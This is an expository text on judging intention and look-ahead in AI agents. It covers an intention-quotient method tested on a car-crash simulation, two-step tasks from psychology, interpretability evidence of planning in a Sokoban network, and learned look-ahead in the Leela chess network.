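In the case study, any verdict requires a scope of at least 0.5. Given that, a quotient of 0.75 or more is evidence of intention, and 0.25 or less is evidence against it. Any other result is inconclusive, so the method adds similar scenarios and averages over all of them. An expert can propose these scenarios by asking, for example, what would have happened if the car had been driving more slowly. A program can also generate them, either by varying chosen features within set limits or by using any valid sequence of situations close enough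 to the original.

The case study is a simulation in which a car hits a pedestrian at a crossing. The road is slippery, and a parked truck blocks the view. Cano Córdoba and colleagues varied where the road was slippery, how slippery it was, how cautious the pedestrian was, and whether the truck was there.

| Scenarios | Intention quotient | Scope of agency |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (the original) | 0.73 | 0.18 |
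| 6 | 0.78 | 0.33 |
| 11 | 0.81 | 0.44 |
| 16 | 0.83 | 0.48 |
| 21 | 0.84 | 0.50 |

The original crash was inconclusive, mainly because the car could have done little to change the outcome. With 21 scenarios, there was evidence that the car intended to hit the pedestrian. A second car was still inconclusive after 100 scenarios, with a quotient of 0.53. A third scored 0.14 after 26, which is evidence against intention. Adding scenarios until the result is conclusive could produce a conclusion by luck, but the first car's quotient hardly changed while its scope to change the outcome grew.

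### A game with dice

Suppose a player has two turns to capture a piece. Attacking captures it with probability 0.6, and doing something else captures it by luck with probability 0.1. The player attacks on the first turn and misses, then does something else on the second, and the piece is captured.

Before the first turn, a player who always attacks would capture the piece with probability 1 − 0.4² = 0.84, and one who never attacks with probability 1 − 0.9² = 0.19. This player's policy is to attack once and then stop, which gives 1 − 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.64. The scope is therefore 0.65 and the quotient is 0.45/0.65 = 0.69. Before the second turn, the scope is 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5, and the quotient is 0 because the player does the least it can to capture the piece. Over the two turns:

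Scope: (0.65 + 0.5) / 2 ≈ 0.58

Quotient: (0.65 × 0.69 + 0.5 × 0) / (0.65 + 0.5) ≈ 0.39

The player had enough influence for us to judge whether the outcome was intended, but the quotient is inconclusive. A player who attacked both times would have a quotient of 1. But if the piece fell by luck half the time, that player's scope would average less than 0.1, and even that quotient would be very weak evidence of intent.

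In *Towards Responsible AI*, Cano Córdoba (2025) lists reasons why an agent that intends an event might still score below 1. Its training may have stopped too early, it may be balancing several goals, or it may have learned in a slightly different environment. He compares the thresholds to standards of proof, which are stricter in criminal trials than in civil ones. He also defines commitment as a quotient that stays high from some point onwards, for as long as the event is possible but not yet certain. As written, any run that ends in the event meets this definition, because that point can be the last situation, where nothing is left to decide.

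A more serious problem is that a high quotient doesn't distinguish an intended outcome from a side effect. The queen sacrifice makes losing the queen certain, whereas a retreat could have avoided the loss. The scope is therefore close to 1 and the quotient is 1, which by this measure is the strongest possible evidence that the program intended to lose its queen. Similarly, the car in the simulation might have been in a hurry and indifferent to pedestrians.

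Extra scenarios can fix this only if they separate the event from whatever else the player might want. If the observer removes the knight from e7, giving up the queen on h7 no longer leads to mate. A program that plays for mate will keep its queen, and its quotient for losing the queen will drop to about zero. Adding a slippery road or a cautious pedestrian is much less effective at separating malice from hurry.

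### Does intention require planning?

Cano Córdoba and colleagues assume that an agent with limited resources can reach a goal only by planning towards it, and they regard reinforcement learning as a form of implicit planning. Cohen and Levesque's 1990 account, as Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner summarise it, is more demanding. An agent intends an outcome only if it has a plan that it justifiably believes will bring the outcome about. Like Bratman, Cohen and Levesque also expect the agent to stay committed to the plan.

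Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality*, argue that an agent can have intentions without planning. A *model-free* agent learns by trial and error which actions to take, without learning to predict their results. Once trained, it looks up an action for each situation. Ashton and Franklin compare this with "System 1", the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's term for fast, intuitive thinking, as opposed to the slow deliberation of "System 2". They warn that psychologists disagree about whether the mind divides in this way.

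Ashton and Franklin's main argument uses a definition by the legal philosopher R. A. Duff. Someone acts with the intention of bringing about a result if they want it, believe the action might bring it about, and act because of that belief. The definition doesn't mention planning. Ashton and Franklin suggest that an agent's reward can stand in for the want. Training makes actions that led to reward more likely, and this can stand in for both the belief and acting on it. They admit this may stretch the word "belief" too far, because the agent doesn't know what its actions will do.

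They also appeal to habit. The philosopher Donald Davidson pointed out that people often act intentionally without deliberating first, as experienced drivers do when they change gear. But Markus Schlosser, another philosopher they rely on, requires a conscious intention at some point, even if only in the past. The driver once changed gear deliberately, but a model-free agent has never deliberated about anything. Habit is therefore a good argument against requiring deliberation before every intentional action, but a weak argument that a model-free agent can act intentionally.

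Under Duff's other test, an effect is intended if the agent would consider the action a failure without it. Ashton and Franklin suggest applying this test to agents with a value estimate, where a sharp fall in the estimate could count as disappointment. If something stopped the rook from reaching h3 after the sacrifice, the estimate should fall sharply. In CoinRun, however, the critic's estimate peaked just before a wall that the agent ran straight through, which is a reason not to rely on this method.

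Ashton and Franklin concede that a model-free agent may count as intentional only when considered together with its training environment. Kenton and colleagues similarly consider a thermostat an agent only together with its design process. Including the training environment explains why the agent learned a habit, but an observer usually wants to know why the trained agent made a particular move.

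The guaranteed-outcome test gives a better reason to separate intention from planning. Suppose a policy network sacrifices its queen on h7 in many unfamiliar positions where mate follows, but not when a pawn on g3 or a missing knight would prevent the mate. Its choices then depend on whether mate is available, so it makes sense to say that it sacrifices the queen to get mate, even if it never works out the rook move in advance. If it also sacrifices the queen when mate is unavailable, the sacrifice is only a habit.

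### What the moves leave out

A program that looks only one move ahead might take the pawn on h7 with its queen because the pawn seems free and the capture gives check, without foreseeing that it will lose the queen. After Black's king recaptures, the program looks one move ahead again and finds mate. It has played the same two moves as a program that foresaw the whole sequence, but when it took the pawn, it did not intend to draw the king to h7 or to give mate. To tell the two programs apart, an observer needs to know what each expected, or at least to see whether it still takes the pawn when there is no knight on e7.

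The researcher must also decide which alternatives were open to the player. Cano Córdoba and colleagues excluded cars that stop when no pedestrian is within 15 metres, because comparing an ordinary car with one that hardly moves would be unfair. Including them could lower P_min and make the ordinary car seem to have had more control over the crash.

Finally, she must guarantee the outcome in a way the player can take into account. She could rule that White wins whatever happens. If an engineer writes this rule into a searching program, every move becomes equally good, and the program no longer has a reason to give up the queen. A policy network trained under the ordinary rules would receive the same position as before and play the same move, so she couldn't infer from its choice whether it wanted to win.

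## Can moves show that a player looks ahead?

*Look-ahead* is computation about future moves that influences the present one, whether a program searches explicitly or a neural network does so internally. A chess program that looks one move ahead and one that foresees a whole combination can play the same moves, capturing on h7 and then giving mate. To detect look-ahead from a player's moves, an observer therefore needs behaviour that a player without it would be unlikely to produce.

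### Strong play and steady progress

Winning games does not by itself show that a player looks ahead. In *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search* (2024), Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues trained a transformer, the kind of neural network behind most language models, on positions from 10 million chess games. The network learned to predict the scores that Stockfish, an engine that does search, had given the moves in those positions. It then played the move with the highest predicted score, without exploring any continuations outside the network. Against people on the website Lichess, it reached a blitz rating of 2895, which is grandmaster strength.

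Stockfish did its searching before the network played any games. But chess has far too many positions for the network to have memorised the answers, so something like look-ahead might still happen inside the network. Researchers have looked for it inside Leela Chess Zero.

Steady progress towards an outcome is not much better evidence. Suppose a program chooses each move from the current board alone, with no memory of earlier moves. Its knight is on f1, a pawn blocks e3, and the goal is to get the knight to d5. It plays the knight to d2, then b1, c3 and d5. A spectator will probably say that it carried out a four-move plan, but the program doesn't need to remember its progress because the board shows where the knight is. From b1, for example, c3 is the right next square however the knight got there.

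An observer can check for memory by giving a fresh copy of the program the position with the knight on b1. If the copy reliably plays something else, the original was carrying information from move to move. If the copy also moves the knight to c3, the manoeuvre is no evidence that the program stored a plan.

Players with no memory of their earlier moves can struggle when several routes are good and the board doesn't show which one they had started on. In overwhelmingly good positions, Ruoss and colleagues' network scored many moves as near-certain wins. It then switched between these options instead of finishing the game, and could even fail to win.

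### When an outcome loses its value

Psychologists have a more demanding test, *outcome devaluation*. *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* (Akam, Costa and Dayan, 2015) describes the standard version. An animal learns to press two levers, each delivering food pellets of a different flavour. The experimenters then make one flavour unattractive, for example by pairing it with illness away from the levers. Finally, they return the animal to the levers but deliver no food, so it can't learn anything new from the results of pressing.

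An animal that predicts what each lever delivers should now prefer the other lever, while one that has only learned how rewarding each lever was in the past should press both as before. The test uses two levers because illness might make the animal less willing to press any lever. Animals often pass the test early in training but can fail it after much more practice, which researchers have interpreted as a shift from planning to habit.

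One way to test whether a game-playing program looks ahead is to change the rules, for example by counting draws as losses, and see whether its moves change. Passing this test is more informative than failing it. A search program would adjust at once, but a trained policy network usually has no way to receive the new rule, so it would play as before even if it had foreseen every draw.

### Habits that imitate planning

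Devaluation gives only a few data points per animal, so researchers developed the *two-step task*, which tests for planning over hundreds of choices. In the original version, the player chooses between actions A and B. Action A usually leads to state *a* and B to state *b*, but on 30 per cent of trials the action leads to the other state. In each state the player makes a second choice, which may bring a reward. The chances of reward drift slowly between 25 and 75 per cent.

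Suppose the player chooses A, lands in *b* by a rare transition, and gets a reward. A player acting from simple habit becomes more likely to choose A again, because A was followed by a reward. A player that plans becomes more likely to switch to B, because B is the better way to reach *b*. Researchers therefore look at how the transition and the reward together affect the next choice.

Akam and colleagues simulated players to test whether this pattern requires planning. They used a simplified version of the task in which common transitions happen 80 per cent of the time and there is no second choice. One state gives a reward on 80 per cent of visits and the other on 20 per cent, and the two rates swap from time to time.

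The standard analysis found signs of planning even in a player that acted from simple habit and ignored whether a transition was common or rare. When this player chooses the better action, a common transition usually leads to a reward and a rare one usually doesn't. These two combinations therefore tend to occur when the player already favours the better action, so it tends to repeat that action afterwards, as a planner would. Adding a term to the analysis for whether the player chose the better action removes the problem.

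A player can imitate looking ahead in a second way that is harder to rule out. Akam and colleagues built a player that treats the last trial's result as a cue and learns by trial and error which action brings the most reward after each cue. The table shows which action becomes more likely after the player chooses A.

| Result of choosing A | Simple habit | Planner | Habit based on cues |
|---|---|---|---|
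| Reached *a*, reward | A | A | A |
| Reached *a*, no reward | B | B | B |
| Reached *b*, reward | A | B | B |
| Reached *b*, no reward | B | A | A |

The last two columns are identical. The cue-based player has learned "after a reward in *b*, choose B" without predicting where B leads. Another of their simulated players also behaves very much like a planner. It keeps a running estimate of which state is currently better and has a fixed response to each estimate.

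These habits also win more than half of trials. If *a* is the better state, choosing A wins with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, and choosing B wins with probability 0.32. Between swaps, the cue-based rule picks the better action 80 per cent of the time, so it should win about 0.8 × 0.68 + 0.2 × 0.32 = 61 per cent of trials. In the simulations, the simple habit won 59.4 per cent and the planner won 64.9 per cent. An animal with a lot of practice could well come to rely on the cues.

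Planning gave no advantage in the original task. The simple habit won on 55.8 per cent of trials and the planner on 55.7 per cent, and simulations in *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* also found no benefit from planning. Researchers still use versions of the task to measure planning in people, for instance in *Cognitive arbitration between candidate dimensions of psychopathology*.

Researchers can make the cue-based habit fail by occasionally reversing the transitions, so that A starts leading mostly to *b*. *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* introduces such a task. After a reversal, the rule "choose B after a reward in *b*" no longer works, while a planner only has to update its beliefs about where the actions lead. The reversal works like a counterfactual position because it breaks a regularity on which the habit depended.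 An observer has to think of that regularity before designing the test.

### How deep a search fits the moves

Another approach is to ask how far ahead a model would have to search to play as the player does. Suppose that in ten positions, a program that searches one move deep and a program that searches three moves deep would choose differently. A player chooses the deeper program's move seven times and the shallower program's move three times. If either program would make the other's choice by mistake one time in ten, the likelihoods are:

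Three moves deep: 0.9⁷ × 0.1³ ≈ 0.00048

One move deep: 0.1⁷ × 0.9³ ≈ 0.00000007

The moves favour the deeper search by 9⁴, or about 6,600 to one.

Van Opheusden and colleagues applied a much richer version of this idea to people in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (2023). Participants played a variant of four-in-a-row, which is simple enough to model but allows deep planning. The fitted model scores positions by features such as three pieces in a row, explores promising continuations, discards poor ones and sometimes misses a feature. Estimated planning depth increased with expertise, both in the laboratory and in a large set of mobile app games. The model also predicted response times and eye movements, which are evidence of how players choose a move as well as which move they choose.

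In *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (2023), Jacob, Gupta and Andreas jointly infer a player's goal and its computation budget, which sets how long the model's planning algorithm runs before the player acts. Like Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' players with random budgets, these players make mistakes because they stop planning too soon. The researchers tested the method on several tasks, including human chess games. It predicted choices at least as well as models that add random noise to good decisions, and stronger chess players had larger inferred budgets.

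Fitted depth depends heavily on how the fitted model scores positions. A shallow search with an excellent scoring formula can choose the same moves as a deep search with a crude one. An observer who fitted a model that only counts pieces to the games of Ruoss and colleagues' network would probably conclude that the network searches many moves deep. There is independent evidence that people consider continuations, so an increase in their fitted depth is reasonable evidence that they are considering longer ones. For an unfamiliar network, fitted depth might only measure how well it judges positions without looking ahead.

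### More time to think

A player that looks ahead should also improve when it has more time, because it can examine more continuations. A lookup table gives the same answer however much time it has. A network that makes a single pass through its layers cannot use extra time either, so failing this test is little evidence that it doesn't look ahead.

Playing better with more time is not conclusive evidence of looking ahead either. In some networks, each pass spreads information from a square only to its neighbours. Such a network might need several passes to carry information about a wall across the board, so extra time could improve its play even if it doesn't consider future moves. To separate these explanations, researchers need a player whose thinking time they can vary and whose internal workings they can examine. The best-studied example plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban.

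### A Sokoban network that behaves like a planner

Guez, Mirza and colleagues introduced the network, called DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019). Its memory is laid out like the board, with a set of numbers for every square. In the version that most later work uses, three layers update these numbers in turn, updating each square from its own numbers and those of its immediate neighbours. The network goes through all three layers three times before each move, and each pass is called a *tick*. It keeps the numbers for the next move.

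The network learned by model-free reinforcement learning, with rewards for placing boxes and finishing levels and a small penalty for every step. It had no built-in model of the game or search procedure. Guez and colleagues chose to judge it by its behaviour. They argued that a planner should cope with new situations, learn from little data and benefit from extra thinking time.

After a billion training steps, DRC solved 99 per cent of new levels. Feedforward networks keep no memory between moves, but a ResNet still solved 96 per cent and a plainer feedforward network solved 92 per cent. Even a small version of DRC whose memory the researchers wiped before every step solved about 95 per cent of the easy levels. So in Sokoban too, a player can push box after box to its target without any memory of its earlier moves. Guez and colleagues built their medium-difficulty set from levels that the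 small DRC with wiped memory failed ten times in a row.

Generalisation provides somewhat better evidence. When training used only 10,000 levels, the main network did 6.5 percentage points worse on new levels than on familiar ones, compared with 33.5 points for a smaller version with one layer and one tick. The main network had trained on levels with four boxes, and its success rate fell by only 3.5 per cent on levels with seven, compared with 18.5 per cent for the smaller version. However, the main network also generalised better when the researchers trained both to copy an expert, so its advantage may have little to do with planning.

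In the third test, the researchers made the agent stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level while the network kept running. It then solved about 5 per cent more of the medium-difficulty levels. A recurrent network without the board-shaped memory did not improve.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, 2024) trained their own copy of the agent and examined where extra thinking time helped. Levels that took more thinking steps to solve tended to have longer solutions. In levels that the agent solved only with six extra thinking steps, it put the first box on a target about four steps too early without them. This fits a player that needs time to work out consequences, although a level with a long solution may also need more time to take in.

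### Walking in circles

Taufeeque and colleagues also noticed that the agent sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box. This would look like dithering to a spectator, and each step reduces the agent's reward. They recorded 13,702 such cycles on medium-difficulty levels, and most began in the first five steps.

Researchers suspected that the agent walked in circles to give itself more time, and tested this in three ways. Making it wait for six steps at the start removed about 75 per cent of the early cycles. When they replaced a cycle with the same number of waiting steps, the agent then followed the same path as it had after the cycle for at least 30 steps in at least 60 per cent of levels. They also trained new agents that could choose to wait, with a smaller penalty than for moving. The smaller the penalty for waiting, the more these agents waited instead of walking in circles.

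The three tests provide unusually good behavioural evidence because they change how much the agent loses by circling or whether it needs to circle, and the agent responds each time as the explanation predicts. Not every circle has this purpose. Some seem to be accidents, and once a level has become unsolvable, the agent circles until time runs out. The tests show that the agent benefits from more computation, but not what it computes.

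### Plans in the activations

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, set three conditions for planning. The agent must form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and act on them.

To look for plans, researchers trained probes on the network's activations at each square. One probe predicted whether the agent would ever push a box off that square and, if so, the direction of the next push. Another predicted the side from which the agent would next step onto the square. The probes had only 160 parameters each and did far better than probes trained on the board itself, so it is unlikely that they were solving the puzzle themselves.

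Taufeeque and colleagues trained similar probes on hard levels. They report F1 scores of 86.4 per cent for the direction of boxes and 72.3 per cent for the agent's own direction. An F1 score combines the share of a probe's predictions that are right with the share of actual moves it finds. The box probe correctly predicted over 90 per cent of box moves 50 steps before they happened.

When Bush and colleagues drew the probes' predictions on the board as arrows, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, several at a time. In some levels, the arrows first formed a short route that a wall made impossible, and a longer route then replaced it. This is the main evidence that the network evaluates plans, and it comes largely from examples. Bush and colleagues also measured the probes' accuracy while the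 agent stood still for five steps, which gives the network 15 extra ticks. The probes' predictions of the agent's later behaviour became steadily more accurate over that time.

The plans also improved while the agent walked in circles, which it tended to do when its plan was poor. At the start of a cycle, Taufeeque and colleagues' box probe scored 51 per cent, compared with 68 per cent at matched moments outside cycles. The score then rose by 0.96 points per step during cycles, faster than the 0.60 points per step otherwise.

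To test whether the plans influence behaviour, Bush and colleagues made levels with a long route and a short one, which the agent normally takes. They changed the activations to mark the short route as one the agent would never use, and added an arrow at the start of the long one. The table shows how often the agent then solved the level by the long route, and how often it did so after random changes of similar size.

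| Layer changed | Agent walks the long way | Random change | Agent pushes the box the long way | Random change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Second | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Third | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The researchers designed these simple levels for the purpose. On hard levels, Taufeeque and colleagues changed the direction of a box as intended in 49.3 per cent of cases. The network resists pushes that would obviously ruin the level, so they also measured how often at least one of the three other directions worked, which was 82.5 per cent of cases. When they stopped intervening, the agent usually found a better plan and followed it.

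Bush and colleagues also followed the network through its first 50 million training steps. The versions in which probes detected plans accurately were also the ones that performed better after waiting five steps. If waiting helped only by giving the network time to process the board, there would be less reason to expect this correlation.

Here the behavioural and internal evidence support the same conclusion. The internal evidence also shows that the network builds its routes from both ends, which its moves alone could not reveal. A model of forward search fitted to those moves would have described the wrong process. Consistent with this, Taufeeque and colleagues found that the thinking time a level needed was unrelated to the number of positions a standard search algorithm had to examine. Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a ResNet that plays Sokoban, so a player that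 remembers nothing between moves may still plan, though it has to start again each time.

### How the network builds a plan

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out much of the mechanism. The network has 96 numbers per square, 32 in each layer, and 59 of these mostly record planned movements. For example, one is high on a square if a box there will go right. Each of the 59, taken across all squares, forms a map of the board that the researchers call a *path channel*. They can read the plan from these maps without a probe.

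The plan forms in several stages, which overlap in time:

1. The network marks first moves next to boxes, targets and the agent.
2. Connections between neighbouring squares extend each route, forwards from a box or backwards from a target. They favour going straight on over turning.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a route and erase its last few steps, so that another route can take over.
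4. Where two directions compete on the same square, each suppresses the other, and the stronger one wins.

In a level with two equally good routes, both were active at first, but one soon suppressed the other. When the researchers cut the connections between the two directions, both routes stayed active.

The 2024 paper concluded with low confidence that the network does not generate several plans and choose the best, but the later work shows competing routes and a mechanism that selects between them. Whether this counts as search depends on how much evaluation a search must involve. The strength of a route does not reflect its length, although training penalised every step. The network tends to select short routes because they connect a box to a target sooner, and the researchers used this to make the agent take the longer of two paths.

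Researchers also tested whether the network relies on plans from earlier moves. Before each step, they erased the stored values in the 59 path channels and let the network recompute them from the current board. The share of levels solved fell by 57.6 per cent. Erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5 per cent, and erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels reduced it by 41.3 per cent. The network therefore needs information that the current board doesn't provide. Some channels hold a later move for one box while another box passes through the same square in a different direction. The network has part of the persistence that Bratman required of intentions, although it readily drops a plan when it finds a better one.

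Taufeeque and colleagues go further and call the network a *mesa-optimiser*, a trained system that pursues a goal through internal reasoning. The evidence for internal planning is strong, and they found the main planning components in four other trained copies of the network. Their claim that path channels also act as a learned value function is more tentative, since they describe a resemblance between the two and list several differences.

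### Does general competence require a model of the world?

The connections that extend a route encode where a push takes a box, so the network has learned part of how Sokoban works. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that sufficiently general agents must learn something of this kind. "World model" has many meanings, as *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out. Richens and colleagues use it to mean an estimate of how likely a given action in a given state is to lead to a given next state.

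The agent receives a goal and chooses actions to achieve it. A goal can have several stages, such as reaching one state and then another, and can include alternatives. The agent is competent up to depth *n* if, for every goal with at most *n* stages, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. In the proof, the agent has to choose between bets.

Suppose the mouse on the icy floor, which slips one time in four, will make 100 attempts to go right. It can start with one action and succeed if it slips at most *k* times, or start with another and succeed if it slips more than *k* times. It can't affect how often it slips, so it should choose the action that is more likely to succeed. If *k* is 10, it should choose the action that requires more than 10 slips, and if *k* is 40, the one that requires at most 40. An ideal mouse switches actions when *k* reaches about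 25, so an observer can infer from the switch that it slips about 25 per cent of the time.

If P is the true probability, the estimate satisfies

|estimate − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For P = 0.75 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.20 when the agent can handle goals of depth 11, and at most 0.065 at depth 101. In experiments with a random environment with 20 states, the method gave accurate estimates on average even though the agents failed completely at some goals. The theorem doesn't extend to agents whose goals concern only the next state, and Richens and colleagues prove that even an optimal agent of this kind may reveal nothing about these probabilities.

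The theorem covers few of the players discussed so far. It assumes that every state can be reached from every other, but a Sokoban box pushed into a corner stays there, and a captured chess piece never returns. It also requires an agent that can pursue a wide range of goals set by an observer, whereas DRC has one fixed task. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that choose at random and can't see everything. It requires competence at fewer goals but still assumes that every state can be reached from every other.

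The theorem also doesn't show that an agent plans. Richens and colleagues say explicitly that it establishes that the agent's policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses one. A version of Block's lookup table illustrates the difference. Suppose someone works out the best action for every situation and every goal up to depth 101, and stores the answers in a table. An observer could work out how slippery the floor is from the table's choices, but the table would never compute a future step.

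## Do chess networks compute the lines that their moves suggest?

Researchers have looked inside Leela Chess Zero to find out whether a trained player computes future steps. The name refers to two different players, which can produce different outputs for the same position.

### A network and an engine

A policy network can choose chess moves on its own, after processing the position once. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues report in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) that a bot using only a Leela policy network reached ratings above 2600 on Lichess.

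The other is the full engine, which uses the network to guide a Monte Carlo tree search. The search repeatedly starts from the current position and works its way to a new one. At each step it takes the move with the highest score, as Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek explain in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025):

score = Q + c × P × √(visits to all moves) / (1 + visits to this move)

Q is the average result the search has found after the move, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. P is the network's probability for the move, and c sets how much weight P gets. The network then evaluates the new position, and the search updates the averages along the path. When time runs out, the engine plays the move the search visited most. The search may take longer to first visit a move with a low P, but if the results after that move are good, Q soon outweighs P.

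The search leaves behind a tree of explored positions, which is internal evidence of a different kind from activations. If most visits went to a queen sacrifice followed by mate, then the engine computed that line and played the sacrifice because of it. The tree can't show whether the network computes anything similar in a single pass. (Fluri and colleagues' consistency checks tested the engine, so they don't show this either.)

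Most of this research uses the same network, a transformer with 15 layers. It keeps 768 numbers for each of the 64 squares and updates them in every layer. First, 24 *attention heads* carry information between squares, and then a *feed-forward* step processes each square separately. After the last layer, the *policy head* scores every move using the numbers for the square the piece leaves and the square it lands on. A *value head* estimates the chances of a win, a draw and a loss.

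The policy head learned to predict how often a search had visited each move, and the value head learned to predict how the game ended. A search program did the calculating for this network in advance, as one did for Ruoss and colleagues' network.

### Future moves in the activations

In one of Jenner and colleagues' puzzles, White gives up a knight on g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White then gives mate with a rook on h4. Jenner and colleagues count moves by both sides, so the rook move is the third. If the network plays the knight move because of the rook move, it should contain information about h4 while choosing the knight move.

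They began with 900,000 puzzles from Lichess and kept only those that seemed to require look-ahead. A much smaller network had to give each of the player's winning moves a probability of no more than 10 per cent, while Leela's network had to give each at least 50 per cent. The small network also had to rate the opponent's reply as likely, so that there was only one line to look for. About 22,500 puzzles remained.

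For each puzzle, the researchers made a small change to the position that ruined the winning move but barely affected the small network's output. They then ran Leela's network on the original position, but overwrote the activations of one square in one layer with those from the altered position. If the network then gave the winning move a lower probability, the original activations on that square held information that the network needed.

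As expected, the most important square was the one the researchers had altered in the early layers, and the one where the first move lands in the late layers. In the layers between, the square where the third move lands became important. Overwriting that square in layer 10 lowered the *log odds* of the winning move by 1.88 on average. Log odds are the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the move's probability, so a fall of 1.88 would take a move from 50 per cent to 13 per cent.

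Jenner and colleagues also found an attention head in layer 12 that often carries information from the third move's square to the first move's square. The head has 64 × 64 = 4,096 entries, one for each pair of squares. In the knight puzzle, they could zero out the entry linking h4 to g6 and leave the other 4,095 unchanged.

Other heads follow the way particular pieces move. When the third move was a rook move, for example, the researchers stopped the "rook heads" from carrying information out of the square where the rook would land. This should prevent the network from computing what the rook would do there.

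Finally, they trained a probe to predict the third move from the activations. The table compares the four tests with their controls.

| Test | Result | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Overwrite the third move's square in layer 10 | Log odds fall by 1.88 on average | 0.55 for the most important of the unrelated squares |
| Cut the link from the third move's square to the first's | Log odds fall by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles | Much smaller effect from cutting the other 4,095 links |
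| Block the third move's consequences in heads for that piece | Log odds fall by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles | Little effect in heads for other pieces, or on a random square |
| Predict the third move with a probe | 92% correct | 15% with an untrained network |

The first three controls are good because they show that the network is sensitive to damage in the particular places where a later move should matter. The control for the probe is weaker. An untrained network has learned nothing about chess, so the probe's low score on one shows only that the probe relies on something the trained network learned. The probe also receives the square where the first move lands, and the puzzles have a forced continuation.

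Jenner and colleagues chose positions where the network was likely to look ahead, so these results don't show how often it does so in ordinary games. Their selection also favours sacrifices. In 83 per cent of the selected puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually to capture the piece, compared with 47 per cent of the original puzzles. Where the two squares differ, the effects are weaker, and cutting the single link has less effect than cutting the other 4,095.

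### Longer lines and alternative lines

In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) looked for moves further ahead in the same network. The fifth move (the player's third) had a clear effect in some kinds of puzzle and almost none in others. It mattered most when the opponent had just captured the player's piece and the player then moved elsewhere, and least when the player captured the piece that the opponent had just moved. The seventh move had a small effect, and a probe predicted its square only slightly better from the trained network than from a random one. Cruz concludes that the seventh move is near the limit of the network's look-ahead.

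The same head in layer 12 also carried information from the fifth move's square, and it responded to the same capture patterns whether they came early or late in the line. Another head functioned similarly mainly in puzzles that don't end in checkmate.

Jenner and colleagues looked at only one line per puzzle, so they called their finding look-ahead and kept the word "search" for comparing several lines. To study alternatives, Cruz needed puzzles in which the network gave each of two first moves a probability of at least 30 per cent. Only 609 of about four million puzzles met this and the other conditions. Disrupting the third move of one line often made the network more likely to choose the first move of the other line.

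We would expect this from a player that weighs two lines against each other, but it could also happen because the probabilities of all moves add up to 1, so lowering the probability of one move raises the total for the rest. The experiment is decent evidence that the network represents later moves in both lines, and weaker evidence that it compares where those lines lead. The groups were also small, with 36 to 111 puzzles each.

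### Calculation or a familiar pattern?

The network may have learned to recognise whole combinations. A commenter on Jenner's post about the paper, also titled *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), gives an example similar to the knight puzzle. A network could learn that moving a knight to g6 is often good when the enemy king is on h8, another piece covers g8, and a rook or queen is ready to move to the h-file. It would then play the sacrifice without working through the positions that follow.

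Removing puzzles that a small network could solve makes pattern matching a less likely explanation, since the small network would detect the simplest patterns. A large network can store subtler ones, though, and Cruz says his results can't distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching. The strength of the effects is also linked to capture patterns, which would make sense if the network had learned a set of templates.

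If a network recognises a combination, represents a later rook move to h4 and needs that information to choose its current knight move, it has used a future move to choose the present one. That is enough to count as look-ahead, and as a short plan, but it doesn't show that the network generates lines for itself or would find a combination unlike any it had trained on.

Jenner also warns in his post against inferring too much about goals. He strongly suspects that Leela's network sometimes compares several lines, but thinks it could do so without explicitly representing the aim of winning.

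### Reading a move from every layer

Sandmann and colleagues found many positions where the network doesn't play the winning move, though one might expect it to if it computes the winning line.

Their method, the *logit lens*, shows what the network would play if its later layers added nothing. To read a policy from layer 9, for example, they remove the later layers' contributions, keep the rescaling steps that those layers apply, and pass the result to the policy head. This gives a policy for the input and for each layer, numbered from 0 to 14.

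These policies play recognisable chess. In a tournament, the policies read from layers 0, 10 and 13 had ratings of 609, 1082 and 1670, and the complete network had 2268. The last layer therefore adds about 600 rating points. But the rankings of moves in the early and middle layers bear little relation to the final ranking.

Sandmann and colleagues use the term *forgotten puzzles* for puzzles in which an earlier layer ranks the solution first but the complete network doesn't. They collected 8,648 of these using the same filters as Jenner and colleagues. The network also had to give more than 50 per cent probability to each of the player's later winning moves once the earlier ones had been played for it. The same filters gave 23,601 puzzles that the network solved.

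The solution involves a sacrifice in 87.3 per cent of the forgotten puzzles. The network plays a quiet move instead in 68.3 per cent of them. Nearly half of the solutions end in checkmate, and about half of those are mates in two.

### One mate in two

In one of these positions, Black can capture a piece on f1 with the queen, giving check. White has to take the queen, and Black then gives mate. The table shows the probabilities of that capture, a bad queen capture and two queen retreats at several layers.

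| Policy read from | Queen takes on f1 | Queen takes on h2 | Queen to d7 | Queen to c8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Layer 0 | 45.7% | 23.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Layer 5 | 66.5% | 23.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
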